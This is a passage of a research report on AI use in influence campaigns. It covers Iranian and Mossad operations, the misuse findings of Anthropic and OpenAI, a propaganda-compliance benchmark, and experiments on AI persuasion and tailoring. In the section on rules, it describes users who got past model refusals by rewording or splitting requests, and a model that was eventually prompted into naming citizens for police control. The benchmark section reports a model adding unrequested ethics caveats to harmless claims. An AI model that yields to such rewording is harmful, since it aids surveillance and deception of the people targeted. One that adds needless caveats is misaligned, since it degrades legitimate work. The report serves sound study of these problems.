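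The forecasts of revolt are also hard to test because the predicted dates kept changing. David Barnea, then head of the Mossad, told Netanyahu that the agency could set off a revolt within days of the first strikes, according to a New York Times account carried in Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli plan to trigger Iranian uprising has failed to materialize* (2026). A Mossad presentation to the cabinet allowed one to three years for regime change, and after the fighting Barnea predicted that it would happen by the end of 2026. Levaton's *Mossad head reportedly removes 2 senior officials behind failed Iran regime-change plan* reports that Barnea's successor, Roman Gofman, has since removed two senior officials who helped develop the plan.

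The Mossad's view of its audience also affected what it wanted to bomb. It believed that an uprising would depend above all on economic distress, so during the war its officials urged Netanyahu to hit power stations and factories. *Mossad's Iran regime-change gamble reaches its moment of truth* (Ilnai, 2026) reports that Trump vetoed this. One senior official explained that "when the food runs out on the shelves, anger will overcome fear". That prediction may have been right, but the Mossad was proposing to make civilians suffer on the strength of it, and the agency had not foreseen the bazaar protests two months before the war.

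### Iran's campaign abroad

Iran could still spread disinformation during the war, although two days into it analysts thought that this capacity had greatly weakened, according to Bloomberg's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026). Within two weeks, AI-made pictures and videos showed missiles striking Tel Aviv, captured American soldiers and burning US bases. On 1 March Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, and an AI-made video showed the ship on fire.

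Mocking videos and posts spread more widely. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* describes the videos of Explosive Media, which show Trump and Netanyahu as Lego figures and recount their misdeeds in rap songs with an AI-generated voice. The group can make a two-minute video in about 24 hours. It says it is independent, though a representative told the BBC that the Iranian government is a customer. Iranian diplomatic accounts posted similar jokes under their own names and received nearly a billion views in 50 days, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. They also received 22 million likes. Like the declared American accounts of 2022, they attracted an audience without hiding who they were, although many people must have watched for the jokes.

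Iran also has covert networks. Storm-2035, a group of fake personas that had been posting about Scottish independence and the British monarchy, switched to defending Iran within 24 hours of the first strikes. This suggests that its operators had collected followers on one subject to use them on another, though people interested in Scottish independence might not care about Iran. The company Cyabra found a separate set of 47 inauthentic accounts whose AI-made videos of military funerals and weeping soldiers drew over 40 million views. Hundreds of these videos seem to have come from two or three prompts, and there is little sign that anyone tailored them to different viewers.

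Recorded Future, a security company, concludes that AI made Iran's operations faster and larger but did not change its strategy. Iran could not win the war by conventional means, and it still aimed to make the war politically damaging for its opponents. The evidence supports the claim that AI sped up and expanded production fairly well. The company also claims that AI almost certainly made the operations more effective, but the evidence for this is weaker, because it consists mostly of view counts and there is no comparable campaign without AI. AI fakes may also have lost Iran some credibility at home. State media had broadcast AI-made crowds of government supporters in January, and after the war began some people dismissed photographs of real crowds as AI too.

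### The Bluesky study

CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* tried to measure which pro-Iranian messages spread best. The researchers picked 19 suspicious accounts on Bluesky, a social network whose largest national audience is American, by looking for traits that earlier studies had associated with Iran. These included bursts of reposting, links to Iranian websites that the US Justice Department had flagged, and opportunistic changes of subject. The researchers collected 9,012 posts from the accounts' feeds between 28 February and 31 March 2026. A clustering program sorted the posts by topic, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified their narratives, and the researchers grouped these into three themes.

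| Theme | Average reposts | Average likes | Estimated difference in reposts from other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's forces and leaders are victims, yet successful | 45 | 138 | 35% fewer |
| Israel chose this war and drew others in | 54 | 142 | 20% more |
| The war divides and harms Western publics | 150 | 470 | 41% more |

The last column comes from a regression, a statistical model that compares posts while allowing for other measured differences between them. In the raw averages, posts on division got 3.3 times as many reposts as posts praising Iran, but the regression implies a ratio of about 2.2 (1.41 divided by 0.65). Negative posts spread further than positive ones, and toxic language reduced sharing.

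The ranking makes sense because American readers had more reason to share a complaint about petrol prices than praise for Iranian missiles, and polling that CSIS cites found that 61% of Americans opposed the war. But the study doesn't show that Iran caused the sharing. Only about 58% of the posts were the 19 accounts' own. The rest were reposts of other people, and an account that reposts popular complaints by real Americans will appear to have popular content. The selection was also partly circular, since the researchers looked for accounts with familiar pro-Iranian themes and then found those themes in the accounts' posts.

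CSIS says it has not attributed the accounts to Iran, yet it describes "Iran's disinformation campaign" and recommends that platforms use AI agents to find similar accounts for human review. Millions of Americans sincerely opposed the war, so these agents could flag many of them for each real Iranian account. Examining only the most reposted accounts by hand may be more manageable, since two of the 19 accounts received over 5,000 reposts each, far more than the others.

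### At home and inside Israel

The Iranian government shut off its citizens' internet access while Iranian accounts were trying to win over foreigners. Sources disagree about the dates. Recorded Future describes an 88-day blackout from 8 January, but Iranians were receiving alerts on 28 February, and Dagres wrote in mid-May that the internet had been off since the war began. The 88-day figure may refer to the wartime shutdown, since 88 days from 28 February would end in late May. The blackout blocked foreign appeals to Iranians and made it harder for protesters to organise. It also deprived researchers of the posts they would need to judge what effect either side's messages had.

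Iran paid people inside Israel to act on its behalf. Israeli authorities say that it has recruited dozens of Israelis through the messaging app Telegram in the past couple of years, mostly to stir up strife by starting fires or writing anti-government graffiti. The method resembles Russia's use of hired vandals in Paris. Benjakob, who had reported on suspected Iranian accounts, told NPR that his wife received a Jewish memorial candle at her office and that he got a message saying she would need it if he did not stop. Making this threat required only his phone number and his wife's place of work, not an understanding of public opinion. He infers that Iran hired Israelis to carry it out.

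The best-documented Iranian use of AI to study a target also focused on an individual. Recorded Future recounts Google's finding that an Iranian hacking group, trying to break into accounts, gave Google's Gemini model a person's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a reply. For influence campaigns, OpenAI had earlier caught Storm-2035 using ChatGPT to write for different personas in several languages, and Iranian institutions have used Anthropic's Claude for planning. It is unknown whether the makers of the Lego videos or the funeral scenes used AI to choose their audiences, and they could have learned what angers Americans from American newspapers.

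Iran has also bought tools for analysing its own population. An investigation by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories, based on leaked company records, found that firms with ties to the security services have run FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system, since 2019. A cybersecurity researcher told the network that all the evidence pointed to its use during the January crackdown, but the investigation did not confirm this. FindFace can map a person's contacts from camera images, which gives the police a list of people to question but does not show what those people believe.

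## Influence campaigns found inside commercial AI services

Anyone who plans an influence campaign with a commercial chatbot leaves a record on the company's servers. The company's investigators can read plans, profiles and drafts that outsiders normally see only after a leak, such as those from the Social Design Agency and GoLaxy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers nine influence operations that used its model Claude. OpenAI published at least four reports on similar uses of ChatGPT between February and October 2026.

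### What the companies can see

Social media platforms usually notice a campaign once its posts are circulating. An AI company may notice it earlier, while people are still choosing targets, inventing personas and writing instructions for staff. Users also reveal details that help identify them. Several Iranians, for example, hid their location from Anthropic but told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were.

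Anthropic cannot track material once a user takes it elsewhere, so it relies on public sources, other companies and outside investigators to find out what happened next. It can also miss parts of the planning, because some users arrive with finished talking points and others divide their work between several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had shut down the year before, so each company had seen only part of that actor's activity.

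### Dossiers on individual Iranians

The People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran is an exiled opposition movement, and the National Council of Resistance of Iran is its political front. Anthropic linked a network of Claude users to the movement and found that at least four of them worked for the council's official media. Their references to a contract, an approval committee and the movement's leaders suggest central direction, though Anthropic could not verify the extent of that direction.

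The network collected material from more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran, and grouped them by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. It also impersonated a real activist. The operators used Claude to copy his style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, and then to hold live political conversations with his contacts. The network built psychographic profiles of dozens of people from 51,944 archived messages.

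If there were 50 such people, that would be about 1,000 messages each. GoLaxy's plan for sorting Taiwanese public figures allowed about a dozen news articles per person, and people are more candid with a friend than with a reporter. The Mojahedin network therefore had much better material for its profiles. But some of the messages presumably came from the false activist, and Anthropic found no evidence that the profiles helped to persuade anyone. The operators also did not always use the profiles, and once sent the same invented headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

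Iran punishes support for the Mojahedin severely. The activist's contacts apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account, so they could not judge the risk of replying. The Iranian police could also use the profiles if they obtained them.

In public, the network used AI-made avatars that looked and sounded like ordinary Iranians to promote the programme of the council's leader, Maryam Rajavi. Its Instagram accounts avoided naming the Mojahedin in their first posts. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because the material spread only through the network's own media and supporting accounts. The rating does not reflect what happened in the private conversations.

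### Voters in 222 Malaysian constituencies

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build an election platform and sold access to it. The company presented the platform as a defence against disinformation, but in its own documents it advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The platform combined census figures, election data and millions of voter records to profile voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies, emphasising tensions over race, religion and royalty.

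This is segmentation by place, and its weakness is that a census can show that most of a constituency's voters are rural Malays, but not which of them would change their vote over an insult to a sultan. The delivery methods also didn't suit the analysis. The platform ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a sham news site called Malaysia Pulse, neither of which reaches voters by constituency, so the company may have known a good deal about a district without being able to target the people who lived there.

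Clients could choose how many artificial views a post or account received. Anthropic saw a request for a million views in support of Malaysia's prime minister, though this does not show that he knew about it. The platform's own dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official. Anthropic could not verify these figures, and even accurate figures would mostly reflect how many views somebody had ordered.

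The operators also wrote dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. The company had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two and found no sign that it had reached real communities.

### Iran's propaganda offices

Three other accounts belonged to people working in or for Iranian state institutions. The institutions were the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which has cultural attachés abroad; the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

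These users mostly used Claude for office work. Claude helped the first institution write plans for the supreme leader's funeral and a nine-part portfolio of influence projects abroad. The Mashhad office ran a "content factory" called Catapult, where dozens of activists reworked the security services' public statements under personas with no visible connection to those services. The Bina user had Claude write in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesman. During the 2026 war, the operation also attributed false claims to American research institutes, including RAND and Brookings.

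The institutions divided their audiences mainly by language, working in six and planning to expand to 20. They also kept databases of foreign officials and Iranian opposition figures, but Anthropic describes nothing as detailed as the Malaysian voter data. The planners put more effort into disguising who was speaking, and one user described the attachés' role as "not to be the narrator, but the director".

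Anthropic rated the three operations together as Category Three. Much of the spread it observed was on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging platform, in channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards. The best evidence of an audience therefore comes from inside Iran, although much of the planning concerned foreigners. Some of the material attacked the Bahá'ís, a religious minority that the government persecutes, and it could harm them even if no foreigner saw it.

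### A radio station in Bangui

In the Central African Republic, Russian fighters help protect the government. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local FM station. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, which tipped off Anthropic about the operation, had found that the Russian mercenary group Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

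The user supplied the topics and a pro-Russian, anti-French line, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that appeared to come from local journalists. Claude also helped manage those journalists by drafting contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user had it recommend which staff to keep or dismiss based on their article scores. The user also forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents and tracked opposition politicians.

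The operation involved hardly any audience analysis. The user had the style of pro-Russian Telegram channels analysed and copied, but Anthropic reports no study of the listeners. The operation still reached Category Four, Anthropic's highest rating among these cases, because the station broadcast the material every day and local news outlets carried it. Across all nine cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content. Of the four operations described here, the two that studied their audiences most closely got the lowest ratings. Four selected cases cannot establish a rule, but in these, broadcasting to regular listeners clearly did more for reach than detailed audience profiles did.

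In the most dangerous request, the user wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. A broadcast that named a man as a militant could have got him arrested or killed even if most listeners did not believe it.

### Influence for hire

BBS was one of several commercial operators. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The agency sometimes rewrote one story with opposite slants for different audiences. In Kenya, one user produced batches of 50 tweets praising the energy minister, and used the same template to advertise retail brands.

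Another company, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, was still piloting a system that had features of both audience research and surveillance. The system gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and had it estimate each writer's location, political leanings and membership of one of six groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural. The resulting briefings, in formal Arabic, recommended counter-narratives. S2T had also prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts.

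Hired firms make attribution harder. LKM's 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo mostly supported the Congolese government, which is in conflict with Rwanda, but Anthropic could not establish who had paid for them. Such firms, like the Social Design Agency, also have a commercial reason to show clients large numbers.

### OpenAI's reports on China

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia and later became prime minister. The plan was to attack her on immigration, the cost of living and supposed far-right connections, and to stir up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish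 a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

OpenAI found posts that matched the status report, but few people had seen them. No copy of the campaign's YouTube video had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108. The evidence was probably incomplete, because the user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts within days.

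The other status reports described a much larger effort, which its staff called "cyber special operations". The user claimed that 300 people worked on it in one province. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and now investigates such cases for OpenAI, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The user's unit reported more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

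Much of this work was meant to silence particular dissidents rather than persuade the public. The user described false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, pressure on their families, and operators who posed as American immigration officials to frighten one of them. According to the status reports, some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI could not confirm every claim, but it found fake obituaries and impostor accounts that matched the descriptions.

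In June OpenAI reported on two more groups of accounts. One probably belonged to staff at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. Its accounts posed as Americans from many backgrounds and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. The other group criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and requested cartoons showing President Trump but not Xi Jinping. OpenAI rated this activity Category One.

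OpenAI needs data centres, and related accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, so the company has an interest in showing that China is behind such criticism. However, it acknowledged that the concerns about electricity prices were genuine and that the campaign had apparently not changed public opinion.

### How much engagement the companies found

Both companies found that most posts drew little response. Their ratings are nevertheless quite different.

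| Category | Anthropic's cases | OpenAI's cases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kenyan political tweets | Chinese posts about data centres and tariffs |
| 2 | Mojahedin network; Malaysian election platform; LKM's news sites | |
| 3 | Iranian institutions; fake news for rural Bangladesh; Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Posts from a content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar |
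| 4 | Radio in the Central African Republic | Defence of a Russian sect leader held in Argentina; pro-Russian articles in African media; Iranian fake journalists |
| 5 | | Russian-run research centre in Latin America |

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, writes that few of OpenAI's cases rise above Category One or Two. That may be true across all the campaigns OpenAI has tracked, but most of those it rated in these reports scored higher. The companies choose which cases to publish, so the table does not show that campaigns using ChatGPT do better than those using Claude.

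The high ratings came mainly from material published in real news outlets. Seven fake Iranian journalists placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that their social media comments attracted little attention, and Johnson adds that the articles often drew few comments too.

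"Dark Clark", the operation that OpenAI rated Category Five, ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank whose Latin American employees apparently did not know they worked for Russians. The operators also spread forged recordings. In one, spread during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed water company employee said that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The government denied this. Johnson attributes the rating to such denials and to fact-checks, which suggest that the claims had spread widely enough to worry officials. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. This may link the campaign to the radio operation in Bangui, but OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to Politology.

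In August, OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign that used other people's reputations to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. According to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026), 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Council on Foreign Relations) reports that the institute listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

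The best evidence on what AI-written text contributes comes from the Rybar case. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 on an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but the size of the account's following probably mattered much more than the text. OpenAI said the Russian and Iranian operations it exposed in October "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

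Engagement was low partly because Anthropic shut down several of the campaigns before they could build an audience, so nobody knows how far those campaigns would have spread.

### The rules and how users got round them

Anthropic's usage policy forbids surveillance and profiling without consent, dossiers on activists and journalists, and networks of accounts that conceal their coordination. OpenAI looks for "covert influence operations". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines these as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions. The definition requires deception, not just persuasion, so it would cover the Pentagon's fake Filipino accounts but not a truthful leaflet signed by an army.

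Government customers can get different terms. In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including detecting covert influence campaigns, but kept its restrictions on disinformation campaigns. Under the announced terms, an agency could therefore use Claude to study a foreign audience but not to deceive it. Outsiders can rarely check this, because the contracts are seldom public. None of Anthropic's nine published influence cases began in the United States, which may mean that American agencies are following the rules, using other models or working under terms that allow more.

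After a refusal, users often changed the request and continued the project. When Claude objected to scoring Central African journalists on political criteria, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. When it identified one of the Malaysian dossiers as political defamation, the user negotiated milder wording. In a surveillance case, Claude refused to write a Chinese report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese Communist Party's term for suppressing dissent, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for police control.

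A model usually assesses one request at a time, and most requests in a campaign look ordinary because legitimate companies also need employment contracts, dashboards and translations. Two Iranian security units benefited from this. According to Anthropic, Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but fulfilled many of their requests for surveillance software. Investigators who can read an account's whole history can more easily recognise its purpose, but the model may have done much of the work by then.

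### InfoOpsBench

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily 17 models would write posts promoting claims from state propaganda. The researchers' company, pattrn.ai, collects about a million items a week from outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Software extracts the claims, removes duplicates and estimates how harmful each claim would be if it were false and many people believed it. The researchers sample 50 high-harm claims each week and exclude any that an automated fact-check finds true.

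Each model receives every claim in four versions of a request, from a plain instruction for a post to one that gives the model a role, such as a campaigner. None of the versions mentions propaganda or where the claim came from. Another model then judges whether the response leaves out the claim, weakens it, repeats it or makes it worse. A model's integrity score is the percentage of responses that neither repeat the claim nor make it worse. The judging model agreed with human reviewers on this 92.3% of the time.

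In July 2026 the scores ranged from 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The Ministral models made the claim worse in more than 60% of responses, for example by inventing details. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did so, but it repeated the claim in 44.5% of its responses. Overall, the models complied most often with the plain request, so operators may not need an elaborate pretext.

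A model could also score well by avoiding politics. Quelle and colleagues therefore tested the models on 50 harmless factual claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-founded claims critical of China. The table gives the percentage of responses in which selected models promoted each kind of claim.

| Model | State propaganda | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
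| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63 | 98 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 98 |

Haiku got the top score partly because it is cautious in general. It often added unrequested advice on journalistic ethics, even to harmless claims, and the judge counted this as weakening the claims. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both Chinese models, promoted most harmless claims but few claims critical of China. This looks like censorship, and a filter run by Kimi's provider blocked 55 of 200 requests about the China-critical claims before the model could answer.

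The test covers less than the companies' investigations do. All its requests are in English, and it measures whether a model will write a post, not whether anyone would believe it. It does not cover profiling voters, managing staff or building software. Claude models had the three best scores, yet people used Claude for all nine of the operations Anthropic described.

### Campaigns that leave no record

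Anthropic says it publishes its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Both companies also benefit from appearing vigilant, and they can report only the campaigns they detect. The published cases are therefore good evidence of what some operators do, but not of how common it is.

Open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which Storm-1516 may have used, run on the user's own computer, so the developer has no such record. The Chinese police user claimed that teams in one province had experimented with two other such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. People who run models on their own machines are probably more careful than those who reveal their government employer to an American chatbot, so the published cases may make influence operators look clumsier than they are.

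Bans can also push users towards these models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that some users had switched to open-source models when the company's safeguards became too inconvenient, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this did not affect the finished system, which runs on local models.

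## Experiments on whether analysing an audience makes persuasion work

AI companies can read what an operator asked a chatbot to write, but they can't see whether it changed anyone's mind. Experiments can measure this because researchers decide who receives a message and compare those people with others who did not. Researchers have studied whether AI can persuade people at all, whether it is more persuasive when given information about them, and whether real-world campaigns change opinion or behaviour. Claims about AI propaganda often treat these as one question, although a strong result on one provides little evidence about the others.

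### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with people who argue competitively or professionally. In three of the four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table gives the change in agreement relative to people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

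| Human persuader | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. They still lost. (The AI's lead in the last row comes from that experiment alone, in which it did slightly better than its overall average.)

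The AI's advantage seems to have come from how fast it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. The advantage depends on people reading one long reply after another, and a leaflet or phone alert is too short to hold 37 claims.

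AI can also change what people do. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI increased the signing of real petitions by up to 19.7 percentage points. But the fact-heavy conversations that shift opinions most were less effective at producing political action, so a campaign that tested its messages only for their effect on attitudes could choose the wrong ones.

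When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Similar experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found larger effects.

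### Cambridge Analytica

Long before chatbots could generate persuasive arguments, political consultants were promoting the idea that persuasion depends on knowing the recipient. Cambridge Analytica, a British firm, claimed to infer voters' personalities from data and choose advertisements to match. In 2018 it became the centre of a scandal over the alleged misuse of data on 87 million people, most of them Americans, and closed soon afterwards, according to Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes*.

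In 2017, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), opened an investigation into political uses of personal data, and it reported to a parliamentary committee three years later. According to a Silicon UK headline, it concluded that Cambridge Analytica had not been involved in the Brexit vote. The regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed, and also fined two campaigns for leaving the EU, Vote Leave and Leave.EU. The law firm Wiggin reports that the ICO would also have sought to act against Cambridge Analytica over its handling of data if the company had still been trading.

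These findings concern data protection and who worked for whom. They do not show that the personality profiles changed any votes, although the scandal left many people with that impression. Like the Social Design Agency and GoLaxy, Cambridge Analytica had a commercial reason to exaggerate.

### Tailored and generic messages

Researchers testing tailored messages need to compare them with a good generic one, since a tailored message may work simply because it is well written. A study that MIT News reported in 2023 made this comparison and found that choosing each person's advertisement by one attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best one. The advantage varied a great deal by issue. The researchers matched messages to groups using results from earlier tests on real people, so a foreign army that cannot survey its audience has to guess which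 message suits which group.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 match messages to readers. Their 8,587 participants, recruited online in the United States, first gave personal and political details. Some then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had tailored to those details, others read one tailored to false details, and others read a generic message. A control group read no message. The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points.

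| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Tailoring appeared to help only on digital privacy, but messages tailored to the wrong person did just as well there, so matching the message to the reader cannot have been the reason. Using nine personal details worked no better than using one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) later stressed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that they had tested one model with one style of instruction, and that they expected other experiments to find some advantage from tailoring.

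A much larger set of experiments found that personalisation had a very small effect on persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. In some versions the model was given the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and in others the researchers had also trained it on data that included age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive. Holding a conversation instead of showing a fixed message added about 3 points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

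In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran two American experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on a single generic message. But they designed the experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points. Their findings on tailoring are compatible with the larger study's, those on conversation less so.

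#### A widely repeated figure

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from a 2025 study of online debates, in which GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent raised the odds of agreement by 81.2% compared with human debaters. This figure combines the effect of using AI with the effect of having the data. The researchers also compared GPT-4 with and without the data, which isolates the data's effect, and originally reported the difference as statistically significant. In September 2026 they found a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) now puts the increase in odds at 48.7%, with a margin of error from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so the data may have helped a lot or not at all.

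*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, repeats the older reading of the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. It also describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, but its own experiment cannot test that assumption because every group except the control received personalised messages.

#### Evidence on the other side

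Some studies do show a benefit from tailoring. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found in four studies that AI could help match political advertisements to people's personalities and make them more persuasive. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that a pop-up warning did not remove the advantage of tailoring. These results may mean that personality is more useful for tailoring than age or party, or that short advertisements gain more from tailoring than long arguments do.

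The 2026 results are mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested AI-written charity appeals in two studies. Tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first, and appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026), an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation in a fictional scenario with 407 participants. The most persuasive version was neutral in tone and used no personal context.

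The penalty for a wrong profile matters to any campaign that infers its profiles from posts. Let *g* be the number of points that correct tailoring gains over a generic message, *l* the number that wrong tailoring loses, and *w* the share of profiles that are wrong. Tailoring pays only if (1 − *w*)*g* is greater than *wl*, which means that *w* must be below

*g* / (*g* + *l*).

The 2025 experiments give 0.43 for *g*, and the 2024 averages give 3.08 for *l* (6.20 minus 3.12). With these values, tailoring would do harm if more than about 12% of the profiles were wrong. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different formats, and because Hackenburg and Margetts made their false profiles wrong on purpose, whereas a slightly wrong profile would presumably do less harm. But an analyst who infers strangers' values from a few posts or news articles could easily be wrong more than one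 time in eight.

In all these studies, the person is already reading the message. The studies test whether knowing about that person makes the argument more persuasive, and they leave out the earlier decisions about whom to address, when and through which channel. Audience analysis could be quite valuable for those decisions even if it adds almost nothing to the wording. The Mossad's exposure of Rostam Ghasemi, for instance, depended on choosing the right official and having a photograph of him.

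### Outside the survey

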